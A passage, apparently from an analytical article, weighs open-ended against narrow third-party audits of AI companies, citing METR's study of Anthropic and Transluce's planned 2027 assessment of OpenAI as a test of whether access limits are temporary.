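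Open-ended investigation is the best answer to Power's objection, but it takes more work and is harder to check. METR's study of Anthropic took eleven weeks, and readers couldn't check the redacted evidence. A narrow audit of whether a report came out on time takes little work, and anyone can repeat it. Outsiders still have to trust somebody's judgement on the questions that matter most for a release, though that person may now be someone who doesn't work for the company.

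Transluce's agreement will provide an early test. Transluce plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, and by then it will have published which of its first requests OpenAI refused. If OpenAI then gives access to the areas it had closed, its claim that this was only a first phase will look credible, but if the second assessment examines only the same areas more thoroughly, Power's explanation will look more plausible.
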